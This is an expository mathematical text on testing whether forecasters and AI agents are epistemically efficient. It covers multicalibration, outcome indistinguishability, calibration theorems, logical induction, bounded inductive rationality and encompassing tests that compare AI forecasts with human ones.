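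Let $\mathcal C$ be a list of groups, $f(x)$ the forecast for case $x$, and $Y$ the outcome. The forecasts are multicalibrated with tolerance $\alpha$ if, for every group $S$ in $\mathcal C$ and every forecast value $v$,

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,Y-v \mid x\in S,\ f(x)=v\,]\,\big|\le\alpha$$

The full definition lets the condition fail on a fraction $\alpha$ of each group, because nobody can check a forecast value that hardly any cases received. In the barometer example, $\mathcal C$ could contain the group of all days and the group of days when the pressure fell. The forecaster passes on the first group but is off by 0.15 on the second.

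This is the formula for epistemic efficiency, except that the observer knows only the forecast and whether the case belongs to a particular group. The groups may be numerous and may overlap. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggest using every group that some limited kind of computation can pick out, such as all groups defined by a combination of four attributes or by a small decision tree. This collection of groups then serves as the observer class.

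A weaker condition, multi-accuracy, only requires the average forecast in each group to be right. Suppose every day has a 50% chance of rain, and a forecaster announces 100% on a random half of the days and 0% on the rest. The forecasts average 50%, so they pass, but anyone who looks at them individually can see that they are far too extreme.

### Why correcting failed tests comes to an end

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give an algorithm that produces multicalibrated forecasts:

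1. Start by forecasting 50% for every case.
2. For each group and each forecast value, rounded to a grid, compare the forecasts with how often the event happened.
3. If the gap is larger than the tolerance, shift all the forecasts in that set by the gap.
4. Repeat until no set fails.

Correcting one group can spoil the forecasts for another group that overlaps with it, so it isn't obvious that the algorithm ever stops. The proof that it does follows the average squared distance $D$ between the forecasts and the true probabilities $p^*$. Suppose a set makes up a fraction $\beta$ of all cases, and its forecasts are too low by $\delta$ on average. Raising them all by $\delta$ changes $D$ by

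$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(p^*-f-\delta)^2-(p^*-f)^2\big]=\beta(\delta^2-2\delta\cdot\delta)=-\beta\delta^2$$

Every correction therefore brings the forecasts closer to the truth overall, even if it worsens the calibration of some other group. $D$ starts at no more than 0.25, because no probability is more than 0.5 away from 50%. If the algorithm only corrects gaps of at least five percentage points, in sets with at least a tenth of the cases, each correction lowers $D$ by at least $0.1\times0.05^2=0.00025$, so it can make at most 1,000 corrections. In practice the algorithm has to estimate the gaps from data, so the proven bound is looser, but the argument is the same.

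In the barometer example, the algorithm starts from the forecaster's 70%. Raising the forecast to 85% on the days when the pressure fell lowers $D$ by $0.5\times0.15^2=0.01125$. The other 100 days are now the only ones with a forecast of 70%. It rained on 55% of them, so the algorithm lowers their forecast to 55%, and $D$ falls by another 0.01125. The total reduction is 0.0225, the same as the improvement in the Brier score.

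The corrections reduce accuracy very little, if at all. They can make any existing predictor, such as a neural network, multicalibrated while increasing its average squared distance from the true probabilities by at most $6\alpha$. Where the corrections change the forecasts a lot, they improve them. An agent whose forecasts are scored this way therefore has little reason to leave a known bias uncorrected.

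### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

A group is only one kind of test. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, allow any procedure that tries to tell the real world from the world as the predictor describes it. For each case $i$, the predictor's probability $\tilde p_i$ can generate a simulated outcome $\tilde o_i$, by tossing a coin that lands on 1 with that probability. A distinguisher $A$ receives a case with either its real outcome $o_i^*$ or a simulated one, and outputs 1 or 0. The predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability for a class $\mathcal A$ of distinguishers if, for every $A$ in the class,

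$$\Big|\Pr[A(i,o_i^*;\tilde p)=1]-\Pr[A(i,\tilde o_i;\tilde p)=1]\Big|\le\varepsilon$$

One distinguisher outputs 1 when the pressure fell and it rained. It outputs 1 on 42.5% of days in the real records, but on only 35% if rain is instead drawn at random with the forecast probability of 70%. The forecaster fails for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.075.

How hard the tests are to pass depends on what the distinguisher may see of the predictor. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts whether patients will survive for five years. They define four levels of access:

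- With no access, the board sees only patients' files and their real or simulated outcomes. Passing is then roughly equivalent to multi-accuracy.
- With sample access, the board also sees the program's prediction for each of these patients. Passing is roughly equivalent to multicalibration.
- With oracle access, the board can also ask for predictions about any other patient it likes.
- With code access, the board can read the program itself.

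If the distinguishers are circuits of size $s$ with no access or sample access, a predictor of size about $s/\varepsilon^2$ can pass, however complicated the real world is. If they have oracle access and can make up to $q$ queries, the general construction gives a predictor of size about $s\cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$. Dwork and colleagues give strong evidence that a large increase is unavoidable. Their evidence relies on a common assumption about how long it takes to count cliques, which are sets of points in a network that are all connected to each other. A fast distinguisher can use the predictor's answers to easy problems to check its answers to harder ones, which the distinguisher could not have solved alone. Dwork and colleagues conclude that people who audit risk predictions, for example in criminal courts, should at least be able to query the program.

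A claim of efficiency must therefore specify whether the observer can query the agent. Someone who can run a weather model on invented weather maps is a stronger observer than someone who knows as much about weather but can only read the model's daily forecasts.

A predictor can pass every test in the class and still be badly wrong. Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no distinguisher in the class can tell which half a patient belongs to. A predictor that gives everyone a 50% chance of survival passes, so it is efficient relative to the board, even though it is wrong by 50 percentage points about every patient. If someone develops a blood test that separates the two halves and the board starts using it, the predictor fails.

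### A coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

An agent's reports on its own calibration are less useful than they seem, because of a theorem in Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). The theorem applies to a coherent Bayesian forecaster, whose forecasts of rain all come from one probability distribution over every possible history, updated each day on what has happened. Suppose a rule selects days using only information the forecaster has before the outcome, such as "the pressure fell" or "the forecast is close to 30%". If the rule selects infinitely many days, the forecaster assigns probability 1 to the gap between its average forecast and the frequency of rain on those days shrinking to zero in the long run.

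The reason is close to Samuelson's argument about futures prices. Each day's error has an expected value of zero under the forecaster's own distribution, so the errors must average out.

Suppose the forecaster announces a temperature each day, chosen so that they think the day's maximum is equally likely to be above or below it, and 80% of the maximums turn out to be above. By the forecaster's own distribution, whether each maximum exceeds the forecast is like an independent toss of a fair coin, so they have to attribute the result to luck. If they start raising their forecasts because of their record, they are no longer following the distribution they began with. Dawid thought they should raise them anyway, and that the need to do so counted against coherence as a universal standard of rationality.

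The statistician Joseph Kadane replied that no person could specify such a distribution, because it would have to anticipate every future discovery and how the forecaster would respond to it. He also pointed out that no finite run of errors contradicts a claim about the infinite future. Coherence is a mild requirement. A person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one is coherent, and is also certain of being calibrated. A coherent agent is confident in its own calibration whether or not it is right, so that confidence is not evidence of efficiency.

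Dawid wondered whether some distribution might be calibrated no matter what happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that none is. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, gives a simple version of the counterexample, in which it snows on a day if and only if the forecast chance of snow is below 50%, so every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

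Belot also proves that every forecaster fails on typical sequences of weather, where "typical" has a topological sense. These sequences repeatedly include long stretches in which the weather does the opposite of the forecast. Real weather doesn't respond to forecasts, though an opponent in a game or a crowd of traders might. The result rules out an agent that is efficient in every possible world, but a claim of efficiency is only about one domain in the actual world.

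### Passing tests without knowing the subject

In the counterexample, the weather depends on the exact forecast. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can still become calibrated on any sequence, without knowing anything about the weather. The weather may depend on the forecaster's method and past forecasts, but not on today's random draw.

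For example, suppose the forecaster uses only multiples of 10% and keeps a record for each. On days with a forecast of 60%, it has rained five more times than the forecasts implied, and on days with a forecast of 70%, five fewer. Today the forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between 60% and 70%. Rain would make the record worse if the coin chose 60% but better if it chose 70%, and a dry day would do the reverse. Whether or not it rains, the two effects nearly cancel on average, so large errors don't build up. The forecaster can always find either a forecast value with no error or two neighbouring values like these, because a forecast of 0% can only be too low and a forecast of 100% can only be too high.

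The method also becomes calibrated reasonably fast. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) shows that the calibration error beyond a fixed tolerance can shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ days, and proves that this rate is the best possible in general. After 10,000 days, this excess error would be on the order of one percentage point.

A good calibration record is therefore poor evidence that a forecaster knows the subject. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One alternates between forecasts of 100% and 0% and is always right, while the other always forecasts 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. Foster and Hart recommend judging expertise by the Brier score.

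They also show how to "calibeat" a forecaster, which means achieving a Brier score no worse than the forecaster's refinement score. The simplest way is for an observer to replace each forecast with how often it has rained so far on days with that forecast. If it has rained on 62% of the days when the forecaster announced 70%, the observer announces 62%. The observer needs only the forecaster's record to do this, so if this method noticeably improves an agent's forecasts, the agent is not efficient even relative to a very weak observer.

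Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that a very broad class of tests, not just calibration, cannot reliably expose an ignorant forecaster. These tests use only the daily forecasts and outcomes, and someone announcing the true probabilities would be very likely to pass them. For each of these tests, a forecaster with no knowledge of the subject can be just as likely to pass, whatever the outcomes are.

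The proof treats the test as a game in which an opponent chooses the probabilities that govern the weather and the forecaster chooses the forecasts. A forecaster who knew the opponent's choice could announce the true probabilities and pass, say, 95% of the time. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that a forecaster who doesn't know the opponent's choice can guarantee the same pass rate by randomizing, so some random way of forecasting passes at least 95% of the time against every opponent. Shmaya (2008) extended this kind of result to practically any mathematically definable test of day-by-day forecasts.

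These theorems are consistent with a claim of efficiency, because if an ignorant forecaster passes every test that an observer can run, the observer can't use those tests to predict its errors. But they undermine the inference from "this agent passes our tests" to "this agent understands the subject, so it will pass other people's tests too". That inference needs more evidence, which can be obtained in several ways.

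One way is to test the forecaster on information it didn't have. A forecaster without a barometer can't pass the barometer test by hedging, unless it has some other way to tell the two kinds of day apart. If it passes, it must have learned something about the weather that the barometer also measures.

A test can also demand forecasts for situations that may never occur. *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that some tests do defeat ignorant forecasters, but only by using predictions that depend on data nobody has seen yet. On Monday, for example, the forecaster might have to announce the chance of rain on Friday for each of the eight possible patterns of wet and dry days in between. A human forecaster would soon find this tedious, but an observer can easily get these forecasts from a computer program by running a copy of it on each pattern.

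Sandroni's proof also shows that a strategy exists without showing how to find it. The forecaster has to know the test in advance, and for a complicated test the strategy may take far too long to compute. But passing an ordinary calibration test takes very little computation, so a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can still do it.

A larger class of tests also helps. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, proved that if two sequences of forecasts both meet a sufficiently strong calibration criterion, they must agree in the long run. To see why, suppose one forecaster's probability of rain is at least ten percentage points higher than another's on infinitely many days. The frequency of rain on those days can't match both sets of forecasts, so at least one forecaster fails a test that selects exactly those days. The forecasts they agree on still depend on the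 available information, so people with barometers and people without them can have different correct forecasts.

The same selection is useful with finite data. An observer with their own forecasts can take the cases where their forecast was, say, ten points higher than the agent's and check whose forecasts were closer to the truth on average, so they don't need to guess where the agent might be wrong.

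### What a passed test is worth to someone who has to decide

People usually use forecasts to make decisions, and a calibrated forecast has some value for any decision. Foster and Hart (2026) prove that calibration under the Brier score implies calibration under every bounded proper scoring rule. These are rules with limited penalties that give the best expected score for announcing the true probabilities. They also prove that such calibration is equivalent to having no regret in the long run, which means that someone who always takes the best action for the announced probability could not have done better by consistently responding to that forecast in another way.

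Suppose a market trader can cover a stall for $60 a day, and rain does $100 of damage to an uncovered stall. Covering is worthwhile whenever the chance of rain is above 60%. If the forecast is always 70%, the trader covers the stall every day and pays $60, which is less than the average of $70 a day for never covering it. No other way of using that forecast would have cost less. But a trader with a barometer covers the stall only when the pressure falls, which happens on half the days. Damage on the other days averages $55, so the overall cost is $57.50 a day.

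If covering the stall cost only $40, both traders would cover it every day, and the barometer would save no money. So the same predictable error can matter for one decision and not for another. An observer who wants to show that an agent's forecasts are inefficient for some purpose should choose tests that are relevant to that purpose.

The test must also specify its scoring rule in advance. Foster and Hart show that calibeating, unlike calibration, does not carry over from one rule to another. In their example, one set of forecasts calibeats another under the Brier score but not under a different proper rule, even though both sets are perfectly calibrated.

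### Choosing the tests, and what a longer list costs

Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022), in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, use the example of a self-driving car that has to recognise obstructions on the road to show why the choice of tests matters. A car with a 1% error rate could still be dangerous if all its errors involve parked vehicles rather than leaves. If there isn't enough data to make every kind of error rare, one can still choose distinguishers that detect the dangerous kind. The paper suggests that a predictor with an average error of 0.2 that these distinguishers can tell from reality with an advantage of only 0.01 may be preferable to one with an error and an advantage of 0.1 each.

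For a claim of efficiency, the natural tests are whatever the observer would actually use to correct the agent. These can include measurements, simple rules, other models' forecasts and a person's judgement. Researchers have included human judgement in multicalibration tests to detect expertise that an algorithm lacks. The list of tests could also be infinite, as in logical induction, where the tests are betting strategies.

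Searching past results for a test that the agent fails is as unreliable as picking fund managers by their past returns. If the observer tries 1,000 useless signs, each of which splits the 200 days into two random halves, the best one will probably seem to separate the halves by more than 20 percentage points.

Solving this problem takes surprisingly little extra data. Checking the average error in one group to within five points, with 95% confidence, takes about 740 cases by Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on sampling error). Checking 1,000 groups at once takes about 2,100 cases in each, and a million groups about 3,500, because the number of cases needed per group grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Rare groups require sampling many more cases overall. If a group makes up 1% of the population, collecting 2,100 cases from it takes about 210,000 cases in total.

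Building a predictor that passes takes more data than checking one. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) determines how much more, up to logarithmic factors. For an average calibration error of $\varepsilon$ in the worst group, the number of cases needed grows as $\varepsilon^{-3}$, compared with $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for calibration without groups. The upper bound builds on an algorithm from 2025. The original multicalibration algorithm had a weaker guarantee of $\varepsilon^{-7}$ by the same measure. The lower bound also applies to randomized predictors, a case earlier results had left open.

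The higher data requirement applies only if the list of groups grows as the tolerance $\varepsilon$ shrinks, though the list can grow very slowly. A fixed list of $k$ groups divides the cases into at most $2^k$ cells, and forecasting the average in each cell keeps the amount of data needed growing as $\varepsilon^{-2}$. But even 20 groups can produce about a million cells, each of which needs data.

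Observers may also want more than the average to be right. An agent might predict a company's average profit correctly but consistently understate how much profits vary. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) gives the cost for several such cases, again apart from logarithmic factors:

| What must be right in every group | Data needed | Effect of halving the error |
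|---|---|---|
| Average | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | 8 times as much |
| Average and mean absolute deviation | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | 16 times as much |
| A quantile and the average loss beyond it | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | 16 times as much |
| Average, variance and skewness | $\varepsilon^{-5}$ | 32 times as much |

Computing time can be a worse obstacle than data. The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues goes through the groups one by one, so a million groups take about a thousand times as long as a thousand groups. If the groups have a convenient structure, a learning program may find a failed test without trying every group. But Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, in general, doing this is as hard as weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a slight pattern in data that no simple rule fits well. Cryptographers rely on some problems of this kind being infeasible. An agent may therefore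 have an error that a test on the list would reveal, although nobody has the computing power to find that test.

The list is also limited by what people have measured. If somebody starts recording the pressure, or finds a useful blood test, an agent that passed every earlier test may fail. Dwork and colleagues point out that this can happen only a limited number of times, by the argument about squared distance. Each new measurement that exposes a large enough error leads to a correction that moves the forecasts at least a fixed amount closer to the truth, and the initial distance was finite. The limit can still be large. For gaps of five points in a tenth of the cases, it is 1,000 corrections, as before, and nobody can tell how many corrections remain by looking at the tests an agent has already passed.

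## Agents that no bounded trader or hypothesis can beat

An agent can have all the information it needs to answer a question and still be unable to answer it because the calculation would take too long. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) illustrate this with a choice between a certain payment of 0.6 and a payment equal to the $10^{100}$th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. The definition of π determines this digit, but computing it is probably infeasible.

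Under standard decision theory, the agent should choose the digit if it is 1 and the certain 0.6 if it is 0. This is correct but useless to an agent that can't predict the digit better than chance. Such an agent should value the digit at 0.5 and take the 0.6.

That valuation violates the laws of probability, which require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the digit is 1, ordinary arithmetic implies that it is, so an ideal reasoner has to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. The usual defence of these laws is that anyone who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. But a bookmaker who knows the digit can arrange such bets against anybody who doesn't, so only an agent that knew every mathematical fact would be safe.

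Logical induction, a theory of beliefs, and bounded inductive rationality, a theory of decisions, weaken this standard. They require only that no opponent with limited computing power can keep beating the agent over an endless series of problems. Neither determines what odds to give today on one particular digit.

### Prices for mathematical statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats an agent's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a probability of 50% means the agent will buy or sell shares at 50 cents. Every day, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements.

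The traders are programs that look at the prices each day and decide how many shares to buy or sell. They must be fast, meaning that their computing time on day $n$ grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and the prover reaches this statement on day 100. A trader who buys one share a day has risked about $50 by then. After that, every new share costs 50 cents and is certain to be worth $1, so the trader's profit grows without limit.

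To define this in general, let $T_i$ be the trader's purchases and sales on day $i$, including the cash paid or received. Let $\mathbb W$ be a plausible world, which assigns true or false to every statement without contradicting, by the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not", anything on the list by day $n$. The trader exploits the prices if the possible values of its holdings,

$$\mathbb W\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Big)\quad\text{for all days } n \text{ and all worlds } \mathbb W \text{ plausible on day } n,$$

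have a lower limit but no upper limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no fast trader exploits.

Traders can profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in one statement at 20 cents and ten in another at 30 cents, for $5 in total. If the prover then shows that at least one statement is true, the shares are worth at least $10 in total, even if nobody ever finds out which.

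### How the market maker sets prices

With one trader, the market maker sets prices at which that trader doesn't trade. For example, if the trader buys $10(0.7-p)$ shares at price $p$, and sells when this number is negative, the market maker sets the price at 70 cents.

With many statements, one trade can depend on many prices. Garrabrant and colleagues define an adjustment that raises the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. If the trader's orders change continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't make a profit.

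The continuity condition matters because statements can be about the prices themselves, such as "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". A trader that could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other price would trade at every price. If its orders have to change gradually as the price changes, there is some price at which it neither buys nor sells.

A computer can find such prices approximately by trying one set after another. Garrabrant and colleagues let the trader gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, so its total gain never reaches $1.

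To handle every fast trader at once, the algorithm combines them into one. It lists them all and lets the $k$th trader join on day $k$. It runs a copy of each trader with every whole-dollar budget $b$ and scales that copy's trades down by $2^{-k-b}$. The copies can then lose at most

$$\sum_{k\ge1}\sum_{b\ge1}2^{-k-b}\,b=2$$

dollars between them. If any trader could make unlimited profit, the combination would receive a fixed fraction of that profit and lose at most $2 elsewhere, so its profit would be unlimited too. But the market maker never lets the combination gain more than $1, so no fast trader exploits the prices.

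The same argument limits how much each trader can win. A trader's scaled-down profit can't exceed $3, so the $k$-th trader on the list, with a budget of $b$ dollars, can make at most $3\cdot2^{k+b}$ dollars. This limit is $96 for the third trader with a budget of $2, and about $7 quadrillion for the fiftieth with a budget of $1. Every trader's winnings are therefore bounded, but the bound can be high enough to allow enormous errors.

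### What follows for coherence and calibration

Many properties of logical inductors hold because a trader could get rich if they failed. For example, the price of every statement converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying when it was low and selling when it was high. The limiting prices are also coherent, meaning that they form a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the axioms, with every theorem at $1 and every disprovable statement at $0.

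Coherence in the limit is easy to achieve for provable statements, since an agent could assign everything probability zero and wait for proofs. Logical inductors also learn patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes far longer on each new input, and there is no general proof that these are its only outputs. For large enough $n$, a logical inductor is almost certain by day $n$ that the output on input $n$ will be one of the three, even if the program won't finish running for another billion days. It also learns to give the three outputs probabilities that add up to about 1 while it is still uncertain which is correct.

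The price of "this digit is 1" for binary digits far along in π approaches 50 cents as the days pass, provided that no fast method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out a sequence of digits in which 1s are more common or less common than 0s.

The result on bias is closest to the definition of epistemic efficiency. Let $p_i$ be the price of the $i$th statement on day $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A fast program chooses weights $w_i$ between 0 and 1 to pick out cases where it expects an error. The weights may depend continuously on the prices and have to add up to infinity. The average error on these cases is

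$$\frac{\sum_{i\le n}w_i\,(p_i-y_i)}{\sum_{i\le n}w_i}$$

If this average converges as $n$ grows, its limit is zero, so the program hasn't found a lasting directional bias. Calibration is the special case in which the weights select statements priced in some range, such as 79 to 81 cents.

The average error may never converge. Suppose that statements come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and that one unpredictable digit of π per group determines whether its statements are all true or all false. The right price for each statement is 50 cents. But after the group of 1,000, either at least 90% of the statements so far are true or at least 90% are false, so a good forecaster looks badly calibrated. In such cases, Garrabrant and colleagues prove only that the average error keeps returning close to zero. The average error shrinks to zero if the chosen statements are far enough apart for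 a fast program to work out each answer before the next prediction.

### Hypotheses that promise higher rewards

A logical inductor sets prices but doesn't make decisions. An agent could try to use the inductor's prices to calculate the expected utility of each option, but this requires beliefs about options the agent won't take. It never learns how much utility those options would have produced, so experience doesn't correct its mistakes about them. Choosing at random would help, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think a theory of rationality should require agents to randomize.

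They give an example in which the rewards of untaken options are misleading. One option pays a certain 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the certain 0.5 in this very problem, and 0 otherwise. Whenever the agent takes the 0.5, the other option was worth 1, but the agent can't get that 1 because the option pays 0 if the agent chooses it. Their theory therefore uses only the rewards that the agent actually receives.

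In each round $t$, the agent chooses an option, announces an estimate $\alpha_t$ of its reward, and receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The theory compares the agent with a class of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option in each round. It uses these definitions:

- A hypothesis's promise, $h_t$, is the reward it predicts for following its recommendation in round $t$. The agent rejects the hypothesis in that round if $h_t>\alpha_t$.
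- A test set $M$ for the hypothesis is a set of rounds in which the agent chose what the hypothesis recommended.
- The hypothesis's record after $T$ rounds is the total by which rewards exceeded its promises in the tests, $\sum_{t\in M,\,t\le T}(r_t-h_t)$.
- The agent covers the hypothesis if it rejects it only finitely many times, or if the record falls towards minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

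A boundedly rational inductive agent covers every hypothesis in the class and doesn't overestimate its own rewards in the long run:

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\alpha_t-r_t)\le0$$

Suppose the agent faces the bet on π repeatedly, and in round $t$ it chooses between the $2^t$th binary digit and a guaranteed 0.6. The rule against overestimation achieves little by itself. An agent could choose the digit every time and alternate between estimates of 0 and 1. It would pass because its estimates and its rewards would both average 0.5.

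Coverage rules this out. One hypothesis always recommends the certain payment and promises 0.6, which is exactly what the payment yields. Its record is therefore always zero, and the agent can reject it only finitely many times. From some round on, the agent's estimates are thus at least 0.6. Since the agent may not overestimate, it has to earn at least 0.6 on average. If it can't predict the digits, it can do this only by taking the certain payment in nearly every round.

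If the certain payment is 0.4, the same hypothesis only forces the agent to earn 0.4. But another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent's choice of test rounds is unrelated to the digits, the record rises by 0.01 per test on average, so the agent can't keep rejecting this hypothesis. The same holds for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. The agent's estimates therefore approach at least 0.5, and it has to choose the digit in nearly every round to earn that much.

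A hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.9 also outbids an agent that estimates 0.6. The agent has to keep testing the hypothesis, but its record falls by 0.4 per test on average and reaches about −40 after 100 tests, which justifies the agent's rejections. When the alternative is a certain 0.6, the agent loses 0.1 per test on average. It can make this loss negligible by testing less and less often, for example in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

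The agent needs the promises to test rules fairly. Suppose it chooses among numbers and receives the number it picks as its reward. If it tests the rule "take the largest" only when all the numbers are small, and a worse rule only when some are large, the worse rule will have the higher average reward. Comparing each reward with what the rule promised in that round removes this bias.

To show that such agents exist, Oesterheld and colleagues construct one that holds an auction among hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its wealth if that is lower. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, so even one that has lost all its wealth can eventually afford another test.

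### Efficiency relative to a stated class

Instead of perfect rationality, both theories require that an agent make no errors that a stated class of opponents could keep exploiting. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) calls their main results precise formulations of the efficient-market hypothesis. Logical induction corresponds to epistemic efficiency, where the observers are fast traders. Bounded inductive rationality corresponds to instrumental efficiency, where the observers are hypotheses that propose better choices.

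An opponent outside the class may still beat the agent easily. Someone who knows the digits of π would choose the digit whenever it is 1 and the certain 0.6 whenever it is 0, and would average 0.8. The agent averages only 0.6 but still meets the criterion.

The agent also needs more computing time than the hypotheses it covers. Oesterheld and colleagues prove this for their theory by contradiction. If a hypothesis had enough computing time to work out the agent's choice, it could always recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis without ever testing it, which violates coverage. The theory therefore can't guarantee efficiency relative to observers who can simulate the agent.

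Meeting the criterion doesn't determine how well an agent does, either. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two boundedly rational inductive agents can learn to cooperate almost all the time, or they can end up with barely more than they would get from mutual defection.

Another limitation of the theory is that it evaluates each choice only by its immediate reward. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.6 but limits the agent to 0.1 in each of the next ten rounds, while another gives 0.5 and has no later effects. A hypothesis that recommends the first option and promises 0.6 is correct each time, so the agent learns to choose that option whenever it can. It then averages about 0.15 per round, whereas always choosing the second option would give it 0.5.

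### Guarantees in the limit and guarantees now

Both criteria are of little help in deciding whether to rely on an agent today. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. It could price every statement at zero for the first billion days and still meet the definition. Yudkowsky's notion of efficiency, by contrast, is about the errors an agent makes now.

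A general deadline is impossible. Suppose a computable rule gave, for every theorem and every threshold below $1, a day after which the theorem's price stays above the threshold. A program could then decide whether any statement is a theorem by searching simultaneously for a proof and for a threshold that the price fails to stay above after its deadline. One search would always succeed, because the price of a statement that isn't a theorem settles below $1. But no program can decide which statements are theorems of ordinary arithmetic. Deadlines could still exist for narrower sets of questions.

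In the auction, the wait can be very long even for a simple decision. In one version that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, the $i$th hypothesis receives an allowance of $1/(ni^2)$ in round $n$. The agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance, so over the first 1,000 rounds it overestimates by at most about 0.012 per round on average. But the tenth hypothesis on the list needs about $6\times10^{25}$ rounds to save enough allowance for a bid of 0.6. An allowance of $1/(\sqrt n\,i^2)$ shortens this to under 1,000 rounds, but it also lets the agent trust more hypotheses before they have proved reliable, so the limit on average overestimation after 1,000 rounds rises to about 0.1.

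Neither construction is practical. The logical induction algorithm goes through all fast traders by brute force and searches blindly for suitable prices, and nobody can direct it to focus on a particular question. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that no computer can run but that resembles useful methods for combining predictors. They leave open whether a version with a small set of simple traders and approximate prices would work well in a limited domain.

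*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) applies the idea to language models. It proposes resistance to Dutch books by bettors with limited computing power as both a definition of understanding and a training objective. Earlier researchers used Dutch books against language models only to measure how inconsistent the models were, whereas this method trains the model against a bettor that can also learn. A model could become hard for such bettors to exploit and still lose to a bettor that looks for a different kind of inconsistency.

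*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, suggests using logical inductors in games between programs that can read each other's code. FairBot, a well-known program of this kind, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. When its proof search is limited, it either finds a proof or learns nothing. A logical inductor could instead assign a probability to "the opponent cooperates" and revise it while the search continues.

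## Checking whether people can improve on an AI's estimates

To test whether an AI is epistemically efficient relative to a person, an observer needs the AI's forecasts, the person's forecasts of the same events, and the outcomes. The economists Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz described the first step in 1969. The observer fits a straight line that predicts the outcomes $y$ (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't) from the AI's forecasts $f$:

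$$y=a+b\,f+\text{error}$$

If the forecasts are right on average at every level, $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 1. If instead $a=0.1$ and $b=0.8$, events that the AI gave a 90% chance happen 82% of the time, and events that it gave a 10% chance happen 18% of the time. The observer can then improve the forecasts by moving them towards 50%. But this step uses only the AI's own forecasts, so it is about as weak as a calibration test.

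The second step adds the person's forecast $h$ and checks whether the person's disagreement with the AI predicts the AI's error:

$$y-f=\lambda\,(h-f)+\text{error}$$

Economists call this an encompassing test. The weight $\lambda$ is how far the observer should move from the AI's forecast towards the person's. If the AI is efficient relative to the person, $\lambda$ is zero.

### Why beating people on average isn't enough

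Suppose an AI and a person both forecast 400 events:

| AI's forecast | Person's forecast | Events | Events that happened | Mixture with $\lambda=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| 70% | 45% | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 30% | 55% | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| 30% | 5% | 100 | 20 | 20% |

The AI passes the first step, because 140 of the 200 events it gave 70% happened, as did 60 of the 200 it gave 30%. It is also more accurate than the person, with a Brier score of 0.21 against 0.2225. But when the person's estimate is 25 points above the AI's, events happen 10 points more often than the AI forecast, and when it is 25 points below, they happen 10 points less often. The best weight for the person's estimate is therefore 10/25, or 0.4. The mixture matches how often the events happened, and its Brier score is 0.20.

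Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, derive the best weight in general:

$$\lambda=\frac{\mathbb{E}[(y-f)(h-f)]}{\mathbb{E}[(h-f)^2]}$$

A little algebra turns this into a formula that needs only the AI's Brier score $B_f$, the person's Brier score $B_h$, and the average squared disagreement $D$ between their forecasts:

$$\lambda=\frac12-\frac{B_h-B_f}{2D}$$

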